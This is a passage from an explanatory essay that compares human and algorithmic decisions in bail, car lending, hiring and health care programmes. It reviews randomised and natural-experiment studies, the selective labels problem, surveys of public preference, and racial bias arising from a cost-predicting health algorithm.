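The tie between the algorithm and reform depends on two assumptions. The first is that a unit of harm to claimants counts the same as a unit of public money. If harm to claimants deserves more weight, reform is better. The second is that both remedies work. If reform has an 80% chance of working and otherwise leaves the harm at 100, its expected total of harm and spending is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 110 = 86, so an algorithm that is assumed to work appears 6 units better. But algorithms fail too, and some courts drifted back to their old decisions within a few years of adopting a risk tool. If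 the algorithm also has an 80% chance of working, its expected total is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 105 = 85, and its lead shrinks to 1 unit. Assuming that only one of the remedies can fail biases the comparison toward the other.

### When reform is a real option

Better incentives can make people much more honest, as they did with the auditors in Gujarat. Reform is easiest where one organisation controls the pay and soon learns how the decisions turned out. A bank is in that position, and the American bank in the bonus study put its officers back on salary after about a year.

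Politics can rule out reform, as it often does for judges, because court administrators don't control elections or the press. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) observes that broken institutions need their own reform movements, and that existing ones, such as those in criminal justice, seem to have a mixed record. But opponents can also block an algorithm. In 2020, Californians voted down a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments after an opposition campaign that cost roughly $10 million, according to *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024).

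Poor measurement can also block reform. The researchers in the Indian experiment could penalise loan officers for bad loans because they knew which borrowers had defaulted. Nobody can do the same for a judge's needless detentions because of the selective labels problem, which also affects developers when they train and test an algorithm. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay in The Regulatory Review by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, lists clear goals and relevant, up-to-date data among the preconditions for using machine learning in government. An employer with both could often use them to reward people better. Without them, an algorithm is also hard to train and test, so poor measurement is a weaker reason than politics for leaving reform out of the comparison.

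Sometimes neither remedy works. Narayanan suspects that many employers buy automated screening because they don't know how to choose good staff and the software is cheap. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that it gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Poor human interviewing doesn't justify buying that tool, because there is no evidence that it can pick good workers either.

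### The case for equal standards

Some scholars object that critics hold algorithms to standards they have never applied to people. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, one that runs on brains with limited memory and in organisations prone to groupthink. They argue that officials should ask which kind of algorithm works better, not whether the digital kind is perfect. Their Regulatory Review essay cites the American tax authority's estimate in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's returns to process. Taxpayers would face delays while officials waited for flawless software. But Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case, without presuming that software is better, and to check that each tool improves on current practice.

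Jason Collins makes a similar point through satire in *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, published in Behavioral Scientist. He imagines a society that has always relied on algorithms and is nervously considering a new technology, the human brain. Collins applies the usual principles for responsible AI to the brain, citing real evidence. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71%. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.63.

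The reversal works against anyone who demands consistency only from machines. It is weaker as evidence that machines do better, because the narrator merely asserts that machines' bias has typically been less severe. The narrator also concedes that a human decision-maker gives us someone to hold accountable. And the law already makes demands of human decision-makers. For example, judges must hear both sides, and a higher court can overturn their rulings.

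In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) apply the argument to explanations. Critics often complain that nobody can say how complex models reach a decision. Zerilli and colleagues review evidence that human decisions are often no easier to explain, since the reasons people give may not be what led to their decisions. They suspect that critics ask so much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are.

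Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) summarises in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, support that suspicion. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan or choosing a job candidate from a video interview. They believed they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's. When the researchers first asked them to explain how the human or algorithm would decide, their confidence fell in both cases, but it fell further for the human, and sometimes the gap disappeared.

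These results explain why human decisions feel transparent, but they don't establish how much explanation anyone should have to give. A person who accepts the results could conclude either that algorithms should have to explain less or that judges should have to explain more.

### The case for asking more of algorithms

One reason to ask more of algorithms than of people is that engineers can test a program on thousands of altered cases and then change it. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain to find out what produced a sentencing decision, or rewire it afterwards. Engineers are also responsible for a program's design in a way that nobody is responsible for human nature.

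Bambauer and Risch recount in *Worse Than Human?* that two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because flight-control software reacted to false sensor readings by forcing them into steep dives. The kind of explanation people give each other, that the software was trying to prevent a stall, would have been accurate but of little use for preventing another crash. Engineers needed to know why the design allowed a bad reading to do so much damage.

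This argument justifies a stricter duty to test and explain, but it doesn't justify rejecting a more accurate system merely because it is harder to interpret. If an opaque model missed five cancers in every 1,000 scans and an interpretable one missed eight, insisting on the interpretable model would delay diagnosis for three more patients. Many patients would reasonably prefer the opaque model, provided someone had tested it properly.

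Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denies that stricter demands on AI are a double standard. He accepts that humans are opaque but argues that their opacity is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. He concludes that the same degree of opacity is more dangerous in an AI system.

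Hill's argument is strong for an AI agent built on a new language model, whose failures nobody has had time to learn, but it hardly applies to a points score with seven inputs, because anyone can list everything the score might do. Human experts also vary more than Hill suggests, as the doctors in the Chinese pregnancy check-ups showed.

Another objection is that the two kinds of decision are too different to compare. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi call the claim that machines should decide because people do it so badly the "Awful Human Argument". They reply that human failings don't show that algorithms are better. Algorithms favour what people can count, so they change the decision itself as well as how someone reaches it. Their example is *U.S. News & World Report*'s ranking of American law schools. When some schools withheld their data in protest, the magazine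 kept ranking them with an even cruder formula. Solove and Matsumi add that decisions about people's lives call for emotion and moral judgement, which machines lack.

Critics are right that bad human decisions prove nothing about machines, but we can still compare the results of different processes. A patient can compare a surgeon's death rate with a robot's without believing that they work alike. The objection is much stronger where nobody records the results that matter, such as whether a family felt that a caseworker had listened. Even then, someone has to show that people who handle cases in person use the qualitative information they have, and use it well. Loan officers on the volume bonus met their applicants but gave their own impressions much less weight, so an algorithm that ignored those impressions would have cost that bank less than it would cost a bank with salaried officers.

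Narayanan argues that researchers should compare whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", including the staff who use the model and the procedures for correcting it, because they can learn little from a model's statistics about what happens to people. He also notes that few have tried to measure what human oversight and appeals cost. In the benefits example, suppose the present officers already have an appeals service, but the algorithm needs a new one, which costs 6 units and prevents 3 units of harm. The algorithm's total rises from 80 to 83, and reform becomes the better choice.

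The same principle prevents critics from idealising human institutions, such as Broward County's competence proceedings, where the fees favoured a finding of incapacity.

### Scale, blame, appeal and mercy

An algorithm can repeat one flaw across every case. Suppose that loan officers at different banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and that they make these mistakes independently. A creditworthy applicant who tries three banks has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of being refused by all of them. If all three banks adopt the same algorithm, which wrongly refuses only 5%, it refuses the same people each time, so 5% of creditworthy applicants can't borrow from any of the three. That is 50 times as many people as before, even though the error rate has halved.

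The example depends on the officers' mistakes being independent, and they may not be. If officers at every bank distrust the same minority or earn the same bonus, they will tend to refuse the same people. If their mistakes overlapped completely, the officers would shut out 10% of applicants and the algorithm 5%. A shared flaw in software is also easier to find than thousands of separate human flaws, and one correction reaches every branch. The danger of scale is therefore a good reason for lenders to use different algorithms and for regulators to look for people whom all the algorithms refuse, but a weaker reason to keep the officers.

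Another worry is that nobody takes the blame when an algorithm errs. Narayanan describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when mistakes appear, point to fine print that makes a human responsible for the final decision. The official can reply that the software recommended it. (Owners who keep their models secret make it harder still to assign blame.)

Blame isn't always useful, though, since fear of it led the bail judge in the first section to detain too many people. A court could reduce that fear by moving responsibility from the judge to an institution. But the institution would have the same bad incentive as the judge unless it had to answer for needless detentions as well as for crimes by released defendants. Before adopting an algorithm, a buyer can name the body that will answer for each kind of mistake.

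People may also lose the chance to appeal. In the 2010s, the Dutch government used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Narayanan cites it as one of many such systems, often based on flawed data, that gave the accused no opportunity to appeal. This fault isn't inherent in algorithms, since governments can add appeals to an automated system. But appeals require staff, and governments often automate to save on staff. An evaluator should therefore count only the appeals that the buyer has paid for.

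Mercy is harder to add, because it often depends on someone seeing that a rule doesn't fit the case. Narayanan retells the story of a Facebook moderator who saw a photograph of a white family with a Black child under a caption about a home needing a pet. She recognised it as racist but couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult made by the picture and caption together. Replacing the moderator and her manager with software would not have removed any discretion the company allowed them.

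*Administrative Law in the Automated State* suggests that algorithms may carry out the public's decisions more faithfully but with less empathy. It similarly cautions against overstating how much empathy present bureaucracies have. Officials' discretion can also favour people who have connections or know how to ask. Before counting the loss of mercy against an algorithm, an evaluator can check how often officials now make exceptions, and for whom.

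The last objection is that a bad status quo doesn't justify an algorithm that improves on it. If jailing people for crimes they might commit is unjust, using an algorithm to do it more accurately than judges is still unjust. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short spells in jail do serious harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

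Suppose, in the earlier threshold formula, that a needless detention does 16 units of harm instead of 1, while a failure after release still does 4. The threshold rises from 20% to 80%. An algorithm that detained everyone above 20% would do better than a judge who used 2.4%, but only a comparison with an ideal decision would show that both detain far too many people.

That comparison doesn't show that the court should keep the judge until it can do better. Someone can support replacing a bad practice with a less bad one while still opposing both. But a modest improvement may remove the pressure for a larger one. Many scholars believe this happens, but Narayanan, who shares the worry, admits that it is hard to test.

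### What people prefer

If people object to algorithms making decisions, whatever the outcome, the comparison should include that objection too. Whether people say they object depends heavily on what researchers tell them. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries, and a strong majority in every country preferred a human. In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked participants whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute money, and most chose the algorithm.

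Bambauer and Risch tested which facts change people's minds. They paid American online workers 50 cents each and obtained 3,971 usable responses. Each person read about one decision about a coffee-shop gift card, a traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. The survey randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make it, gave some facts about each and let the person switch.

When respondents knew neither error rate, and cost and speed were equal, 65% chose the human. When the algorithm was faster or cheaper, 65% chose the algorithm. When one decision-maker made many errors and the other few, at least 74% picked the more accurate one at the same price. At that price, 17% chose an error-prone algorithm over an accurate human, but 34% did when the algorithm offered a better deal.

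Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, but this figure is a poor measure of people's general attitude because the survey sometimes made the algorithm cheaper or faster than the human, and never the reverse. Respondents also tended to keep whichever decision-maker they started with. The choices were hypothetical, the respondents were online workers who may be unusually comfortable with software, and the survey left out grave decisions such as criminal sentencing.

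Bansak and Paulson asked about 9,000 Americans to consider decisions about either bail or bank loans. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers. For each decision-maker, they saw the rate of crime or default and the shares of white and minority people whom it wrongly jailed or refused a loan. The researchers varied these figures at random, so humans and algorithms performed equally well on average. When a human was paired with an algorithm, respondents chose the human about 54% of the time for bail and 52% for loans. In the bail scenario, an algorithm could offset this preference with a crime rate 8 percentage points lower.

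Respondents gave each kind of error nearly the same relative weight for humans and algorithms. Most of them therefore don't seem to apply the double standard that scholars debate, although many start with a mild preference for humans or algorithms. That preference largely followed their beliefs about the real world. Those who thought humans were both fairer and more effective at preventing crime chose the human 63% of the time, while those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time.

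Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that preferring a human appears to be a serious mistake when algorithms are known to do better at the task, but may be sensible when nobody knows which is better. The 65% who chose a human without knowing either error rate may only have been guessing that humans are more accurate. An evaluator who has already counted the errors should not count that guess as a further disadvantage of the algorithm. If people still prefer a human when they have accurate information, that is a real disadvantage. But neither American survey varied whether people could appeal or explain themselves to someone, so neither can show how much accuracy people would give up for the chance to do so.

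## Comparing humans and algorithms on the same cases

Comparing the error rates of humans and algorithms is fair only if both faced the same kind of case, and in ordinary business they rarely do. Khoei (2025) explains in *When Models Fail* that American car lenders typically let software approve applicants with clean records and pass the doubtful ones to a credit analyst. The software's loans could then default less often even if the analysts were much better at judging risk.

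Researchers mainly get around this problem by randomly assigning new cases to a human or an algorithm, or by using past cases that were assigned to different decision-makers by chance.

### Random assignment in car lending

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders launched an automated underwriting system and randomly assigned half of all applications to it and the rest to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states led to roughly 140,000 loans.

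The algorithm was a regression equation that estimated default risk from the borrower's credit score, income and other risk factors. The human underwriters used written guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate. Approval by either the algorithm or the underwriters didn't guarantee a loan, because the lender still had to outbid rival lenders for it.

The humans' loans earned an average profit of 26.4% of the money lent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%, and were 1.6 points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. In the published appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the machine accounts for about 49% of the loans, almost exactly its share of the applications. The two sides were therefore lending at nearly the same rate, so the machine did not reduce defaults just by lending less.

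About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their eventual profit. Among the roughly 18,900 loans that had reached the end of their scheduled term, the machine's advantage was 2.5 points in profit and 1.7 points in defaults, so the result can't be due to the estimates.

The economist Sasha Indarte (2021) raised a different doubt in a discussion of the study that shares the title *Rise of the Machines*. The data left out rejected applicants, so the researchers couldn't check directly that the two groups of applicants were alike at the start and had to trust that the firm had randomised them properly.

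### How much of the gap came from incentives

According to Indarte, the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They therefore earned part of their pay for winning the deal, regardless of how the loan performed.

One of the lender's rules made the effect of the underwriters' incentives visible. If a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more interest, which made the bid less likely to win. Underwriters were paid per contract, so they had a reason to prefer risky borrowers whose loans fell just below 125%, while the equation had no such incentive.

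The humans' loans bunched just under the limit, and the borrowers there had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. Jansen and colleagues compared loans between 124.5% and 125% with loans slightly further from the limit on either side. Within 36 months, the humans' loans just below the limit defaulted 6.5 points more often than their other loans nearby. The machine's loans had no such jump. The default gap between human and machine was 8 points wider just below the limit than around it, and the machine's profit advantage rose to 7.5 points, or 27.9%.

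This is better evidence about incentives than the overall gap is. Poor judgment of risk alone wouldn't explain why an underwriter does suddenly worse at 124.9% than at 123%. Dealers may arrange loans to fit under the limit, but random assignment would have sent as many of those loans to the machine as to the underwriters.

The limit explains only a small part of the average profit gap of 2.7 points, though. Loans between 122.5% and 127.5% made up about an eighth of the sample. If the machine's extra advantage of 5.2 points had applied to all of them, it would have added 0.65 points to the gap. It applied only to the narrow band just below 125%, so its actual contribution was smaller. Underwriters may also have gamed the boundaries between other risk tiers, which this test wouldn't detect.

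The gap was also larger for more complex loans, those where default was harder to predict from the lender's old records. The machine's profit advantage was 5.3 points for borrowers with weak credit and heavy debts, and 2.6 points for those with strong credit and light debts. Jansen and colleagues see this as a sign that people have limited capacity to analyse complicated cases.

Indarte suggests that complicated loans may be easier to manipulate, so this gap would also reflect incentives. She proposes checking whether complex loans bunch more tightly under the 125% limit, and whether the underwriters beat the machine at maximising their own pay. The second check would be especially informative, because underwriters who earn less than the machine for the lender but more for themselves are probably not confused by the loans' complexity.

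The experiment compared the machine with underwriters on their existing pay. It had no third group on a better bonus scheme, so it can't show how much of the gain the lender could have achieved by changing the bonus.

### Higher profits and higher interest

Interest rates on the machine's loans were 0.44 percentage points higher than on the humans' loans, in a market where the average rate was about 18.9%. The difference was still 0.29 points after adjusting for the borrower, the car and the loan size.

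On a hypothetical five-year loan of $15,000, a rate of 19.14% instead of 18.7% costs the borrower about $3.60 more a month, or nearly $220 in total. That is about 1.5% of the loan, so higher rates could account for as much as half of the 2.7-point profit gap. The true share is probably smaller, because many borrowers default or repay early.

The lender clearly gained from the machine. Some borrowers may have gained too, since they can lose the car if they default, but those who would have repaid either way mostly paid more than the humans would have charged them. Whether the machine made better decisions therefore depends on whether the principal is the lender or the borrower.

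### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Few courts would randomly assign decisions about a person's liberty to a judge or an algorithm, so most comparisons in criminal justice rely on past records. The main obstacle is the selective labels problem, which also arose in the radiology study. Court records show whether released defendants came back, but not what jailed defendants would have done.

In an invented example, 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 (20%) miss court. An algorithm that sees only the record would release all 100. If the judge jailed the other 30 more or less at random, about 6 of them would have missed court if released. If the judge jailed them because they had talked in the courtroom about leaving the state, the number might be 25, but the court's records would be the same in both cases.

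Researchers lack outcome data only when the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, researchers know what that person did after release and can work out what jail would have prevented.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) bases its study of New York City bail decisions on this asymmetry. The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so a good decision was unusually easy to define. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

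The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It used age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race, and the researchers tested it on 110,938 cases that it hadn't been trained on. It predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

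### Strict and lenient judges

Releasing such people isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge might know the risk and accept it. To find out whether judges were ranking defendants badly, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones, relying on the same court rota that Rambachan later used. The comparison took four steps:

1. Sort the judges into fifths by how often they release people.
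2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient fifth released, whose outcomes are known.
3. Use the algorithm to jail some of these defendants, starting with the riskiest.
4. Compare the result with what stricter judges achieved by jailing more people.

| Compared with the most lenient judges | Rise in share jailed | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
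| Algorithm, for the same fall in failures | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, for the same rise in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The stricter judges jailed about twice as many additional people as they needed to. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have drawn all the additional people they jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

A judge who ranked defendants perfectly by risk but detained too many because he feared bad press would still jail the most dangerous first. New York's strict judges didn't, so a fear of blame that only lowers the threshold for detention can't fully explain their decisions.

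The test avoids guessing how people in jail would have behaved if released, but it assumes that cases reached the judges nearly at random and that the lenient judges were no better than others at spotting bad risks that the record doesn't show. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence for both assumptions.

Their best-known estimates are for an algorithm that makes every decision. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and about 112 of those they released failed to appear. The algorithm could have cut failures to appear by 24.7%, to about 84, while releasing the same share of defendants. Alternatively, it could have cut the number jailed by 41.8%, to about 154, with no more failures to appear.

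These estimates involve releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers couldn't observe how those people would have behaved if released, so they assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The gains remained substantial even when the researchers assumed that the jailed defendants were considerably riskier than their records suggested. But the estimates come from a simulation in which no judge could override the algorithm, and Rambachan found that replacing every decision could do harm.

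The general pattern also appears outside New York. In records of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, the estimated gains were 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail. A logistic regression also outperformed the New York judges, although the more complex algorithm's gains were 25% larger. The judges already had a six-item checklist from a local non-profit, so the comparison was with judges who had some statistical help.

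### A model of the judges themselves

The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. They then used this "predicted judge" to rank defendants by their likelihood of release.

The predicted judge did much better than the real ones. It should have done worse if judges depart from their usual pattern because they notice something useful in court. Whatever made them depart from it, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, mostly made their decisions worse. The Oregon doctors' formula had outperformed the doctors for a similar reason.

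Like that formula, the predicted judge keeps any error common to the people it imitates. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, describes one such error. New York's judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The usual explanation is that judges give the current charge too much weight because it is vivid.

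Fear of blame would produce the same pattern. If a man charged with robbery disappears before trial, the judge who released him looks worse than one who released a shoplifter, even if the shoplifter was more likely to disappear. Nobody has separated the two explanations in these data.

Judges might also have had goals that the algorithm did not account for. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the most obvious ones and found that the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

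### A court where the judge did better

Kleinberg and colleagues tested an algorithm they had built themselves. The tools courts use are mostly older and simpler, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and don't always beat judges.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that dozens of American jurisdictions calculate from a person's age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the score. A county formula turned the score into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person without it. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 people's first arrests.

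The score never decided a case alone, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if it had. When the judge released someone and the score recommended bail, they knew whether that person was arrested again. When the judge demanded bail and the score recommended release, they calculated a best and a worst case, because they didn't know whether the person would have been arrested again if released without bail.

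The judge disagreed with the score in slightly more than 30% of cases, and the score was usually harsher. Following it would have meant demanding bail from more people who wouldn't have been rearrested, without clearly reducing rearrests among those released. The researchers then gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and prompted it to choose between bail and release. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's and would have led to more needless bail.

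Because the rates were unequal, the study shows that the county's formula set a harsh threshold, but not that the underlying score ranks people worse than the judge does. Changing the formula might fix much of the problem.

The result also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The judge was clearly better only if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested. In the earlier threshold formula, this means demanding bail only when the risk is above 1.78/(1 + 1.78), or 64%. The score was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, so for anyone who considers the rearrest worse, the evidence favours neither.

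In Utah, the same score was more lenient than the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, a study by several of the same researchers, analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Among cases in which judges didn't see the score, they demanded cash bail against its recommendation 52.7% of the time, and released someone against its recommendation only 5% of the time. Of the people from whom judges demanded bail against the score's advice, 14% were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both would have released. The judges had apparently picked out a somewhat riskier group, but most of its members weren't rearrested. (Bail may have prevented some of the rearrests.)

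Utah's judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen, including the police officers' written accounts. Hidden information is therefore much less of a problem than in New York. The researchers' conclusion still depends on how one weighs the harms. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the score's influence on judges looks. A court in a third state would have to compare the score with its own judges, because it couldn't safely rely on either result.

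### Lending in a sudden crisis

Car lenders' experience during the pandemic shows that a comparison can also go out of date. Khoei examined 179,968 new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022 by the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. The chance that software would handle an application jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers scoring 719 and 721 are nearly the same, so differences in default rates around these scores can show the effect of automation.

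Before the pandemic, automated and human loans performed about equally well. This agrees with the car-loan experiment, in which the machine's advantage was smallest for borrowers with good credit. After the pandemic began, automated loans became more likely to default than human ones, by 3.6 points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

The direction of the last result is more credible than its size, which is hard to accept when only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. Passing one of the credit-score cutoffs changed who handled the application for only about one borrower in twelve. To estimate the effect on those borrowers, the method multiplies the difference in defaults by about twelve, including any part of it that is due to chance.

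A second comparison gives more plausible numbers. At lenders that relied entirely on software, the 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both software and people. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison is less well controlled, since the two kinds of lender differ in other ways.

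Khoei's explanation is that the models had learned from years when the economy was stable. Government relief had temporarily raised people's credit scores, and the software did not adjust for this. Human underwriters could discount the scores and anticipate layoffs in the industries that the pandemic had hit hardest, though no one recorded their reasoning. Consistent with this explanation, automated loans became larger and longer than those approved by humans after the pandemic began. But they also became more expensive, and the higher interest may itself have caused some defaults.

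The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data. Lenders that used both methods also moved some work back to people during the crisis, but the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points because experienced underwriters are hard to hire quickly. A lender that dismisses all its underwriters after software outperforms them in a good year may be unable to rehire them when a crisis comes.

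### The age of the algorithms

None of these studies tested a current frontier model. The car lender's equation dates from 2013, the New York algorithm was trained on arrests between 2008 and 2013, and Llama 3 came out in 2024. Language models have improved a lot since then, so Llama 3's harshness in Wisconsin is weak evidence about what a model from late 2026 would do.

The older results for statistical models may hold up better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than traditional formulas, possibly because the inputs are few. A more powerful model can't extract much more from an age, a charge and a list of convictions. Newer language models are more likely to help when the file contains police reports, letters or medical notes that older tools couldn't read.

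Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, tested more recent language models on the work of processing mortgage applications, which some firms have begun to give to AI agents. The best model reached an F1 score of 80.8%. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

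The models were also systematically biased in how they treated applicants with non-English names. A method for calibrating the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

Toles and colleagues describe the models' performance as poor, and a lender might well agree that 80.8% is too low. But the lender can't decide from that number alone whether to prefer its loan officers, who might score 95% or 70% on the same files. An evaluator would need to test the officers on those files, under the bonuses and time pressure they normally work with.

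### Four faults to check for

A reader can test someone else's comparison by looking for these faults:

1. *The comparison measures the wrong goal.* Judges who pass sentence have to consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending better won't necessarily pass better sentences. A risk score also predicts what will happen if the court does nothing. If a defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest with or without bail, demanding it achieves nothing. List everything the decision is supposed to achieve, and check which parts the researchers measured.

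2. *The two sides act at different rates.* Find the share of people each side would jail, treat or refuse. If the shares differ, look for a result at the human's rate. If there isn't one, work out how bad one kind of error would have to be, relative to the other, for the claimed winner to win.

3. *Some of the outcomes are guesses.* A study of sentencing in Virginia, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released offenders with the same risk score. Count the cases in which the algorithm would have released or approved someone whom the human didn't. Then see whether the algorithm still wins if those people turn out much worse than their records suggest.

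4. *The cases or the working conditions differ.* Ask who decided which cases went to the software, whether both sides saw the same file, and whether the economy or the law has changed since. Be especially careful with laboratory experiments, which often give volunteers a tidy summary of each case and pay them for accurate predictions. In some of these experiments, people with no legal training matched a commercial risk tool, but in one of the best known they learned after each prediction whether it was right. Later studies without that feedback found people much less accurate. Even those volunteers had no voters to please and no commission to earn, so the experiments reveal little about how an algorithm would compare with professionals who do.

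## Checking what the algorithm was trained to do

The people who decide what an algorithm predicts and supply its data have incentives, even though the algorithm has none. As Ludwig and Mullainathan explain, every machine-learning system consists of two algorithms. A training algorithm works through past cases and produces a second algorithm, which makes predictions about new ones. To run the training algorithm, an engineer needs inputs that describe each case, an outcome to predict (the *label*), and a *loss function*, a formula for how heavily each wrong prediction counts. Human incentives can distort any of these, and each distortion needs its own test.

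### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

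The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Sicker Black patients therefore missed out on places that went to healthier white patients, although the software did not use race as an input.

The bias arose because the developers had trained the software to predict patients' medical costs rather than their illness. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Poverty can keep people from seeing a doctor even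 when they have insurance, and mistrust or doctors' prejudices can reduce the care they get.

Cost was a plausible proxy because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers already have the figures, and one aim of these programmes is to save money. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies use similar tools. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapt the title of Kerr's article to describe the problem. They argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. One reason is that engineers usually judge a model by how closely its predictions match the label, a test the health software passed. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also criticises this way of judging models.

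A better test is to take people with the same score and compare them on another measure of what the principal cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues compared chronic illnesses first, then laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure. The second comparison was worth making because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see doctors may have unrecorded illnesses.

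The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
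| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Total cost was a poor target even for an insurer that wanted only to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on some routine care. An insurer trying to prevent expensive crises would have done better with the avoidable-cost model, which would also have selected more Black patients.

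The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but switched to a label that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

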